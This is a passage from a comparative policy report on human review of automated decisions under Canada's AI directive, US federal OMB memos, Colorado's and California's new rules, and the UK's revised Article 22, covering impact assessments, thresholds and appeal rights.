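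The deduction also raises the raw score at which a human must decide from about 86 to about 101. The housing system would therefore return to Level III if its risk score rose by about ten points, for instance because the department re-rated several effects from "moderate" to "high".

To lower a project's impact level, a department has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project. Adopting the safeguards that the directive requires at the current level isn't enough.

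### What the 2025 review changed

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after the directive's fourth review. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency about systems and their effects, more accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The 2023 text required departments to review and update existing assessments on a schedule. One change is that they must now also approve the updated versions.

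An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, with maximum scores of 126 and 46. The new version requires more detail about the system, the algorithm and the possible effects. Its maximum scores are higher, so a raw score of 30 on an old assessment represents more risk than a 30 on a new one.

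### How departments have used the assessment

Departments have published assessments for some important systems. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one for a model that helps assess applications to extend study permits, and another page lists facial recognition for passports. Impact ratings can be surprisingly low for systems that affect people's income.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine learning system for the workload of Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. The system scored 30 on the older scale, or 24%, which made it Level I, so it needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no human decision. Three more points would have put it in Level II, which requires peer review and notice. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, but this helps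 only people who suspect that something is wrong.

The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the department that handles federal pay, placed an AI assistant for the federal government's backlog of pay cases at Level II at the design stage. A mistake by the assistant could affect a civil servant's salary, but the directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision at Level II, though the department may choose to have one.

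Some assessments appear to be late. The directive requires a department to release its assessment results before a system goes into production. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a "one-shot" model that the department had already used to sort a backlog of Employment Insurance recalculations. An earlier assessment may exist, but this version can't have informed the decision to use the model. The portal gives 27 October 2021 as the release date for the assessment of ArriveCAN, the border app that travellers had been using since 2020. That date alone doesn't prove a breach, because the assessment may cover a feature that the government added later.

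The number of missing assessments is hard to determine. In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. Officials compiled it from impact assessments and other sources, such as access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that the assessments alone were incomplete. Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. They argue that the design of such a register shapes what outsiders can hold officials accountable for, so it isn't a neutral record of what the government does. The government wouldn't need 409 assessments, since many uses of AI, such as filtering spam, involve no administrative decision.

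### "It does not make decisions"

Veterans Affairs Canada uses AI to summarise the medical and service records in applications for disability benefits. The department's *Claim Summary Tool* states several times that the software doesn't make decisions or determine eligibility. The software still requires an assessment, because the scope guide covers summaries that officers use to determine eligibility. The department published an assessment of the tool in February 2026.

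An employee can approve an application without reading all the documents if the summary provides enough information, but must otherwise review the whole file before making a decision. This resembles the American insurance laws, which let software speed up approvals but require a clinician for denials.

The safeguard is sensible because it puts the employee's time where a mistake would hurt the veteran most. If the software leaves out a hearing test that supports the claim, the employee should find it during the full review. But if the summary includes evidence that isn't in the records, the employee could approve the claim without noticing, and the government would bear the cost. The tool links to the original documents, so employees can easily check the summary, but the process saves time only if they leave some unopened.

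Veterans learn from their decision letter that AI helped process their application, and they can request a copy of the summary. They keep their existing rights of review and appeal.

A department that ignores the directive faces consequences from within the government, where the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. Mabkhout, writing in the law journal *Lex Electronica*, notes that directives of this kind guide how officials use their discretion but are not truly legally binding. A family refused by the housing software would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that the process was unfair under general administrative law than if it could show only that the department had miscounted its mitigation points.

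### The American memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for AI in American federal agencies. Its 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, required safeguards for two categories of AI, those affecting people's rights and those affecting their safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

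The new memo puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but keeps much of the old structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies still have AI governance boards and public inventories of their systems. The main change to the risk rules was to merge the two categories into one, "high-impact AI".

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, in the wording quoted by Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. For each such system, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. The law firm Wiley lists them in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*:

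1. Test the system before using it.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train and assess the people who work with it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Offer consistent remedies or appeals.
7. Consult the public and use the feedback.

The memo combines a form of operator control, in the fifth practice, with a form of the right to contest, in the sixth. But the list doesn't require a human to make the final decision. An agency could let a system decide benefit claims and still comply if trained staff could intervene and claimants could appeal.

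An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a system. The agency must publish the waiver, give its reasons and report it to OMB. Without a waiver, an agency must stop or pause any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance.

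### After the April 2026 deadline

Reports from individual agencies since the deadline show problems both with deciding which systems are high-impact and with finding people to oversee them.

The Small Business Administration provides loans and other support to small companies. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general recommended that it improve how it classifies high-impact uses and set up an AI governance board. The whole regime depends on classification, because an agency that wrongly classifies a system as not high-impact doesn't have to follow any of the seven practices or ask for a waiver.

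The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, later made it easier to classify hiring tools as not high-impact. In an August 2026 memo, it advised that AI probably falls outside the high-impact category if it supports the evaluation of applicants or checks quality before a job offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The reasoning may hold for a tool that checks whether a recruiter has filled in every score. It is less convincing for a tool that recommends whom to interview, because a busy recruiter could rely on it for most of the decision.

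Even an agency that classifies its AI systems correctly may not have enough staff to oversee them. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said in October 2026 that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is one official's view, but it reflects a real conflict in federal policy. Agencies often adopt AI because they are short of staff, and the oversight rules then require some of those staff to supervise it.

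### A scale compared with a single threshold

Recruitment illustrates the difference. The Canadian scope guide expressly includes software that screens résumés and chooses the best candidates for interviews. A Canadian department must therefore assess the tool and publish the results, even if the tool is rated Level I. An American agency first asks whether the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. If the agency concludes that the recruiter's own judgment matters more, the minimum practices don't apply.

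The two countries would also treat the housing system differently. Because the software decides who receives the benefit, an American agency would find it hard to deny that the system is high-impact. The agency would have to test and monitor it, provide for human intervention, and offer an appeal or other remedy, but could let it refuse applicants automatically. In Canada, the department would have to involve an official in every decision if it had 61 mitigation points, but in none if it had 62.

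The Canadian scale is better at matching the level of review to the potential harm. Its four levels allow a lighter review for a tool that could briefly delay a fishing licence than for one that could deport someone. Its published scores also make a department's reasoning easier to criticise, because outsiders can see the answers behind them. But the percentages look more exact than they are, because many of the points depend on the department's own opinion of how serious an effect would be.

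The American threshold is simpler, and a system just above it is subject to the full set of protections. Classification therefore matters more, and agencies have more to gain from arguing that a tool only supports a human decision. Canada's scale has a similar weakness at the line between Levels II and III, but a department whose system is rated Level II still has to arrange a peer review and tell the public about the system.

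The two governments also handle exceptions differently. A Canadian department that can't meet a requirement must get approval from two of its own senior officials and then apply to a government-wide review board. In the United States, the agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver without outside approval, so an agency under pressure to cut costs can avoid a requirement more easily than a Canadian department can. The American agency must publish its reasons, whereas the Canadian guide doesn't mention publishing exceptions, so the public may learn about American waivers more easily than Canadian ones.

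## Colorado and California: a human review for people affected by automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, rules in Colorado and California will also bind private companies that use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a home or a loan, unlike the Canadian directive and the OMB memo. Colorado lets people ask for a human review after an unfavourable decision. California requires companies to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, but only where no human took a real part in the decision.

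### Colorado's two AI acts

Colorado passed its first AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as the first American law to place broad obligations on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. The act relied mainly on operator control. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of their systems, and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

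Colorado never implemented the original law. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed its start to the end of June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address the complaints. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It adopts several of the group's recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*.

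The new act omits the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Most of the remaining provisions protect individuals.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that the company uses AI | Required | Required, but a public notice is enough |
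| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

The change matters most for errors that affect many people. If a tenant-screening model rejects too many applicants from one neighbourhood, the 2024 act would have required the landlord to look for the problem before anyone complained. Under the new act, the first person with a duty to look may be an employee who is reviewing one applicant's complaint and sees only that applicant's file.

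Landlords still have a reason to check, because ordinary anti-discrimination law applies to decisions made with software. The new act assigns the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. It also generally voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party.

### Which decisions the new act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other output to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. To be covered, the software must "materially influence" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

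A system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant 41 points out of 100. If the manager rejects the applicant because of the score, the software has materially influenced the decision. It hasn't if the manager rejects the applicant for submitting a forged payslip and would have done so whatever the score. The 2024 act would probably have covered both cases. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that act required only that the output assist the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

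Colorado's act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, so it probably wouldn't cover the software that summarises veterans' disability claims, which Canada's directive covers. It also excludes fraud prevention, so a system like Britain's model for benefit advances could fall outside it.

A person gains the rights to an explanation and a review only after an "adverse outcome". This includes a refusal, a termination or a material reduction, such as a smaller scholarship. Terms also count as adverse if they are materially worse than those offered to similar people and likely to limit, delay or fundamentally alter the person's access. A deposit of $2,500 where other tenants paid as little as $1,500 could qualify, but an extra $20 almost certainly wouldn't.

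Large parts of insurance and health care are exempt despite appearing on the list. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms are treated as compliant for their insurance business. Hospitals, health plans and others covered by the federal health-privacy law are also mostly exempt, except when they make employment decisions. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery must therefore rely on the rules about licensed clinicians.

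### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The applicant with 41 points would have these protections, in order:

1. Before the decision, the landlord must give notice that it uses the software. A prominent public notice or link is enough.
2. Within 30 days after the refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to find out which system and what kinds of data it used.
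3. The applicant can ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct factual errors.
4. The applicant can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent commercially reasonable.

The right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. A rental applicant can correct a false record of unpaid rent but can't demand a particular score. The attorney general's first draft rules would reduce this gap by requiring the landlord to repeat the decision with the corrected data and report the result.

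The act defines human review in more detail than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and know enough about the software to understand its purpose, limits, inputs and the main factors behind its output. Developers must supply instructions for the review where applicable. The act also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", an unusually direct attempt to legislate against automation bias.

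The act weakens these protections by requiring review only where it is "commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. The company that would pay for the review is also the first to judge whether it costs too much.

Applicants can't sue under the act if the company violates it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice. If the attorney general thinks the company can fix the violation, the company gets a notice and 60 days to do so before any action. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period, and the provision granting it expires in 2030.

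A cure period works better for a missing notice, which a company can add to its website in an afternoon, than for an ignored request for review. If a rental applicant requests a review in March and the company holds it in June, the apartment will probably have been rented to someone else. The legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee, so enforcement will probably consist of a few prominent cases.

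### What the reviewer must know and be able to do

The act required the attorney general to write rules on the explanations and the individual rights. The office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revision on 6 October. It adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set out the reviewer's role most fully, though later versions revised parts of it. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who hadn't made the original decision and didn't work under the person who had. The more serious the outcome, the more the reviewer had to know about the subject. Managers could not steer the result or retaliate, and automated decision-making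 software could not assist in the review.

The company had to confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45, suspending the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The answer had to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, and a general description of how the software works was not enough. The company also had to record who reviewed the decision, what evidence was available, when the review took place and what written reasons were given. A regulator could use such records to find a reviewer who upheld 60 refusals in an hour. The state laws on health insurers have no comparable requirement.

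The draft also listed seven factors for deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether the outcome was reversible, the company's size and the cost of the review. The company had to prove that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The company could rebut this only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

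Two of the draft's examples show how much the type of review can vary. In the first, a property company decides not to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The software's data includes violations of the rental agreement but omits that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would be useless, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence.

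In the second, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and software rejects the application. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the shopper's credit score is below the minimum, and confirms the rejection. The reviewer doesn't have to look further into the shopper's circumstances.

This may be sensible for a store card, but it comes close to auditing the machine instead of reviewing the person's case. It is also hard to reconcile with the act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. The department could argue that the credit score is the only relevant evidence when the store applies a fixed minimum. The review won't help a shopper who complains that the minimum makes no sense for someone who has just repaid every debt.

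### Who has to prove that the human mattered

A company can avoid the act if its software didn't materially influence the decision, a weakness similar to the one in South Korea's law. To address this, Colorado's rules presume material influence unless the company proves otherwise.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed the presumption in August. It would apply when software produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person, the decision-maker reviewed that output before or during the decision, and the result was consistent with it. If a recruiter saw a candidate's low match score and rejected the candidate, the employer would have to show that the score didn't matter.

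The department offered two standards for what counts as a trivial factor. Suppose a recruiter relies mostly on an interview and a written test, and gives the match score a weight of 10%. Under the first standard, the score would not be trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, the employer could argue that the score was trivial because the interview and the test played a significantly larger role. It could support this by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial other information, understood the subject and had authority to decide.

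The October revision adopted the second standard, according to Crenshaw (2026), who welcomed the choice for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That standard is better for employers but worse for candidates. A score with a weight of 10% still decides the outcome for a candidate who misses an interview by two points, and that candidate may now get no explanation or review.

Crenshaw still objected to the presumption. A competent recruiter will often agree with accurate software for independent reasons, so agreement doesn't show that the software caused the decision. Crenshaw also argued that the rule penalizes accuracy and gives companies less reason to have humans review decisions at all. The first point is logically correct, but a regulator can't observe a recruiter's reasoning, while the employer can ask recruiters to record their view before they see the score. It is reasonable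 to put the burden on the party that can produce the evidence, provided the evidence is easy to produce.

The Chamber also wanted a grace period or at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which doesn't bind its later decisions. Other business groups raised concerns about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The groups had a strong case on timing, since the rules came out six weeks before they apply.

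The Chamber's complaint about the review itself is weaker. Crenshaw argued that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the rules went beyond this. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it.

Consumer groups, by contrast, objected that deployers could use some provisions of the proposed rules to evade responsibility. EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, reports making this objection in October with the Consumer Federation of America and the campaign group Fairplay. The three had welcomed the rulemaking in July, and in October they called the proposed rules a positive step. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams made the same criticism at the hearing. It applies to the second standard, because an employer that documents enough other information can keep using the score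 without having any obligation to the candidate.

The final rules keep the presumption. Staney quotes two conditions for it: the software produced an output about a person, such as a score or ranking, and the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision. Staney doesn't mention the third, that the result be consistent with the output. The Chamber had asked the department to replace that condition with other factors. If the department removed it without adding those factors, the presumption is now broader than the one the Chamber opposed. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they could disagree.

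### California's test of human involvement

California's regulations on automated decisions come under its general privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology does so when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if that person:

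1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
3. has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An employee who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day fails the second part, so the company must still follow the regulations. But if the employee meets all three parts, the regulations don't apply to the decision, however much the software contributed. The trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower and asked the state to raise it.

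Where the regulations do apply, the company must give notice by the time it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must explain how the technology works, what role any human plays, and how the company would decide about someone who opts out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information and what it produced.

The company must let people opt out of the automated decision or, as an exception, offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. An opt-out protects people better in one respect, because they don't have to be refused first. But companies are free to offer the appeal instead, and most probably will, because an opt-out requires a second, manual process for everyone who wants it, while an appeal involves only people who are refused and contest the decision.

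Many job applicants will get neither, because the requirement doesn't apply to software that a company uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The company is the first to decide whether its software meets these conditions. An applicant with an unusual career, whose application the software misreads, could receive a notice and an explanation but have no right to human review.

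### The same system in two states

Whether a law applies can depend on the size of the company, the type of worker and how much a human is involved. In these examples, every private employer does business in both states, and "large" means meeting at least one threshold in California's privacy act, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

| System | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| A large employer's software scores applicants. A trained recruiter studies every file, and the score sometimes tips the balance. | Covered | Not covered |
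| A small employer's software rejects applicants automatically. | Covered | Not covered if below every threshold |
| A large employer's software rejects applicants automatically. | Covered | Covered, but the hiring exception may remove the opt-out and appeal |
| A large delivery platform's software ends a self-employed courier's contract automatically. | Probably not covered | Covered |

The first example best shows the difference between the laws. California treats a competent recruiter as enough protection. Colorado gives the applicant an explanation and the chance of a second human review, in case the recruiter relied on the software. Colorado's approach costs more, but it doesn't depend on the employer's description of how carefully its recruiters work.

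Colorado's act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. California's regulations also cover opportunities for independent contractors, so the courier in the last example could opt out or appeal under them.

Colorado's act also applies to some data that California's regulations exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). This matters for banks, because California's privacy act exempts much of the data they hold under federal financial-privacy law. Colorado covers insurance and public benefits as well, which aren't on California's list, although its exemption for insurers removes much of the insurance category.

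### Bills to protect workers

California's legislature tried to go further for workers in 2025. SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers or deactivate their accounts. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human to review the output and other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file. Employers would also have had to tell workers about these systems.

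Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools, and he cited the new privacy regulations as a reason to wait.

For a worker facing dismissal, those regulations are a poor substitute for SB 7. An appeal comes after the decision, when the worker may already have lost a month's pay, while SB 7 would have required human review beforehand. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. As introduced, it again restricted automated discipline and firing.

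Connecticut chose a much lighter rule. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, employers there have had to disclose whether AI was involved in the notices they file before mass layoffs. The state could learn how often AI contributes to layoffs, but the disclosure doesn't give workers anyone to appeal to.

### The xAI lawsuit and federal opposition

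Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. Reports conflict on how the suit affects the new act. Mills wrote in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. But the attorney general's office later adopted rules for January, and its promise to focus on the worst violations would have been unnecessary if it couldn't enforce the act. The Chamber was also still asking for a grace period at the end of October.

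The suspension most likely concerned the 2024 act. That act's duties were due to begin at the end of June 2026, but SB 26-189 doesn't replace them until 1 January 2027. A suspension would have kept the state from spending those six months enforcing a law it had already decided to abandon. If the suspension did concern the 2024 act, companies that ignore the new act because of the suit are taking a considerable risk.

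The federal government also opposed the 2024 act. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump used Colorado's act as an example and argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results. That objection is weaker against SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care against discrimination and mostly requires companies to explain and reconsider decisions. The administration could still argue that companies can't easily comply with a different law in every state, and the table above partly supports that.

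Only an act of Congress or a court ruling could displace these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to apply from 1 January.

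## The United Kingdom: from a general restriction to safeguards after the decision

Since 5 February 2026, organisations in the United Kingdom have been allowed to use software alone to make most kinds of important decisions about people, as long as those people can ask a human to review the decision. Before then, an organisation needed a specific justification for leaving humans out. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change by rewriting part of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data-protection law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The new rules apply to both companies and public bodies.

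The old Article 22 barred organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means, unless an exception applied. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by law, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent.

### The new Articles 22A to 22D

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This gives a statutory basis to the regulator's earlier guidance against rubber-stamping, but the article doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful.

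The one factor it names is *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. This matters because a manager can easily check whether an employee was late on Tuesday, but not whether a model's prediction that the employee will resign within a year is right.

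Article 22B keeps a restriction for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. A significant decision that uses such data even in part can't be solely automated unless one of these conditions applies:

- the decision is based entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest

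Organisations also can't make a significant decision without human involvement if their legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose that the law has approved in advance, so the organisation doesn't have to weigh it against the effects on people.

Article 22C covers all significant, solely automated decisions based on personal data. The organisation must have safeguards that:

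1. give people information about the decisions it has made about them
2. let them make representations, meaning put their side of the case
3. let them obtain human intervention
4. let them contest the decision

Most of these safeguards already existed. An older post by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists human intervention, stating a view and contesting the decision as safeguards under the previous rule. The main change is that organisations may now automate many more decisions if they provide these safeguards.

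Article 22D lets the responsible minister make detailed rules by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The minister can add safeguards or make them stricter, but can't amend Article 22C. The more important power is to define meaningful human involvement. A minister could declare that a recruiter who spends thirty seconds on each file is never meaningfully involved, or that such a recruiter is, in which case Article 22C would no longer apply to those decisions even though its text hadn't changed.

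Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C carry the highest fines in the UK GDPR, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* keep the old safeguards for decisions made before 5 February 2026.

### Police and intelligence services

Parallel rules for the police cover only decisions that harm the person. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting a criminal investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody asks. Under the general rules, someone such as a rejected job applicant has to request a human review.

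The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. The restriction on automation does not apply to their decisions if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human who is meaningfully involved should:

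- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The human should review every decision, and must do so before the organisation applies it. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

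The draft's own examples show where it draws the line:

| Decision | What the human does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning an employee about lateness | An HR manager reviews the data from the clocking-in system and decides | Yes |
| Setting a factory worker's pay for each shift from predicted productivity | Nobody reviews or adjusts it | No |
| Offering a bank customer a higher credit limit | Somebody looks only if the customer challenges the result | No |

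These cases are fairly easy to classify. A recruiter who opens every file but almost always agrees with the software's score is harder to classify, just like an American insurer's doctor who does the same. The draft advises organisations to record how the human was involved, which would help.

Some automated results fall outside the rules for other reasons. When a shop's system rejects a type of payment card, it only applies a rule that a human set, so the ICO doesn't regard it as making a decision. A video service's choice of what to recommend is a decision, but usually not a significant one.

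Employees decide the requests flagged by the British model for benefit advances, but any approvals that nobody reviews are solely automated. These approvals are also significant decisions, because the draft counts approving a benefit as a legal effect. The department would then have to give those claimants the safeguards too, though few people contest an approval.

### A job applicant rejected by software

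Suppose a supermarket chain receives 9,000 applications for 60 traineeships. Software scores each CV and an online test, and rejects everyone with fewer than 70 points. One applicant gets 66 because the software doesn't recognise a foreign qualification.

Under the old rule, the chain needed one of the three exceptions. No law authorised the screening, and consent would have been doubtful if applicants had to give it to be considered. The chain would probably have argued that automation was necessary for entering into employment contracts, which was plausible with 9,000 applications but would not have been with 90.

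Under the new rule, the chain doesn't have to show that automation is necessary for a contract.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Justification for leaving humans out | Contract, legal authority or explicit consent | None, unless the decision uses special category data |
| Legal ground for using the data | Required | Required, and can't be a recognised legitimate interest |
| Special category data | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Similar |
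| After the rejection | Human intervention, a chance to state a view and a right to contest | The same, plus information about the particular decision |

The chain should first give the applicant an explanation. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises that a general privacy notice isn't enough. The chain should explain which factors contributed to this rejection and whether it used profiling or another organisation's data. It must also explain how to challenge the decision.

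The applicant can then send proof of the qualification and ask for a human review. The reviewer should consider the new evidence as well as the original data, and must be able to change the result. The chain has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex or the applicant has made several. Article 22C doesn't require it to keep a traineeship open in the meantime, so the applicant could get the result changed after all 60 places are filled.

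The result changes if the CV mentions a year off for cancer treatment and the software uses this in the score. The decision is then partly based on health data, so Article 22B applies. The chain would have to keep that information out of the score or meet one of the stricter conditions.

If a recruiter properly considers all 9,000 files before anyone is rejected, the applicant gets none of the four safeguards, much as in California. But if recruiters read only files that scored at least 70, the applicant's rejection with a score of 66 is still solely automated.

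### What employers were doing

Many employers seem to have misjudged whether their recruitment decisions are solely automated. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards they needed. Many had described their tools as only supporting human decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

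The employers took part voluntarily, and the regulator didn't audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across the country. Employers that wanted to conceal their practices were probably less likely to volunteer. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The case for the change and the case against it

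The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement* presents the data-protection changes as simplifying the law. In *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the law firm Travers Smith calls the result a "more flexible regime". The argument for the change is that the old article was hard to interpret and discouraged useful automation, while the new ones keep the protections that matter to people.

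The point about clarity has merit, because for most decisions the Act ends the dispute over whether the old article was a prohibition or a right. The supermarket chain also no longer has to guess how many applications make automation "necessary".

Automation can also help job applicants. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) notes that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, using criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. In the ICO's research, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs but more wary of online behavioural assessments.

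Another advantage of the Act is that it gives employers less reason to pretend that a human is deciding. Under the old rule, an employer without an exception had a strong reason to pretend, because admitting that software made the decision meant admitting a breach. Now the employer can admit it and provide the safeguards. Some will still prefer a token reviewer, because explanations and reviews cost money.

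Critics object that the Act shifts the burden to the individual. Under the old rule, a company that automated a decision when no exception applied broke the law even if nobody complained. Now a company can automate a decision just to save money, and a wrongly rejected applicant has to notice the mistake, understand it and ask for a review. The ICO warns that people often can't see that they are being profiled, and that children, people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision.

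The duty to explain each decision reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The applicant with 66 points may spot the missing qualification. But an applicant whom the software marked down for a pattern of short jobs may accept an accurate explanation, even if the pattern is a weak predictor of how well they would work. If nobody challenges it, the chain may never learn that the score is a poor guide. The draft guidance advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overturn decisions, but that rate covers only people who asked for a review.

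Someone who gets nowhere with the organisation can complain to the regulator, the ICO, but this may not help much. The law relies on individuals to challenge decisions, so it needs a regulator that deals with their complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that the ICO faced a threat of legal action over claims that it was "ignoring" thousands of complaints. Critics called its new system for sorting them a "digital bin".

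The critics are right that the change weakened protection, but how much depends on the type of decision. A bank that refused loans automatically could often rely on the contract exception before the change, so its customers have lost little. Job applicants and prospective tenants have probably lost more, because it was often harder to show that automated decisions about them were necessary for a contract.

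### What Parliament kept, and what is still missing

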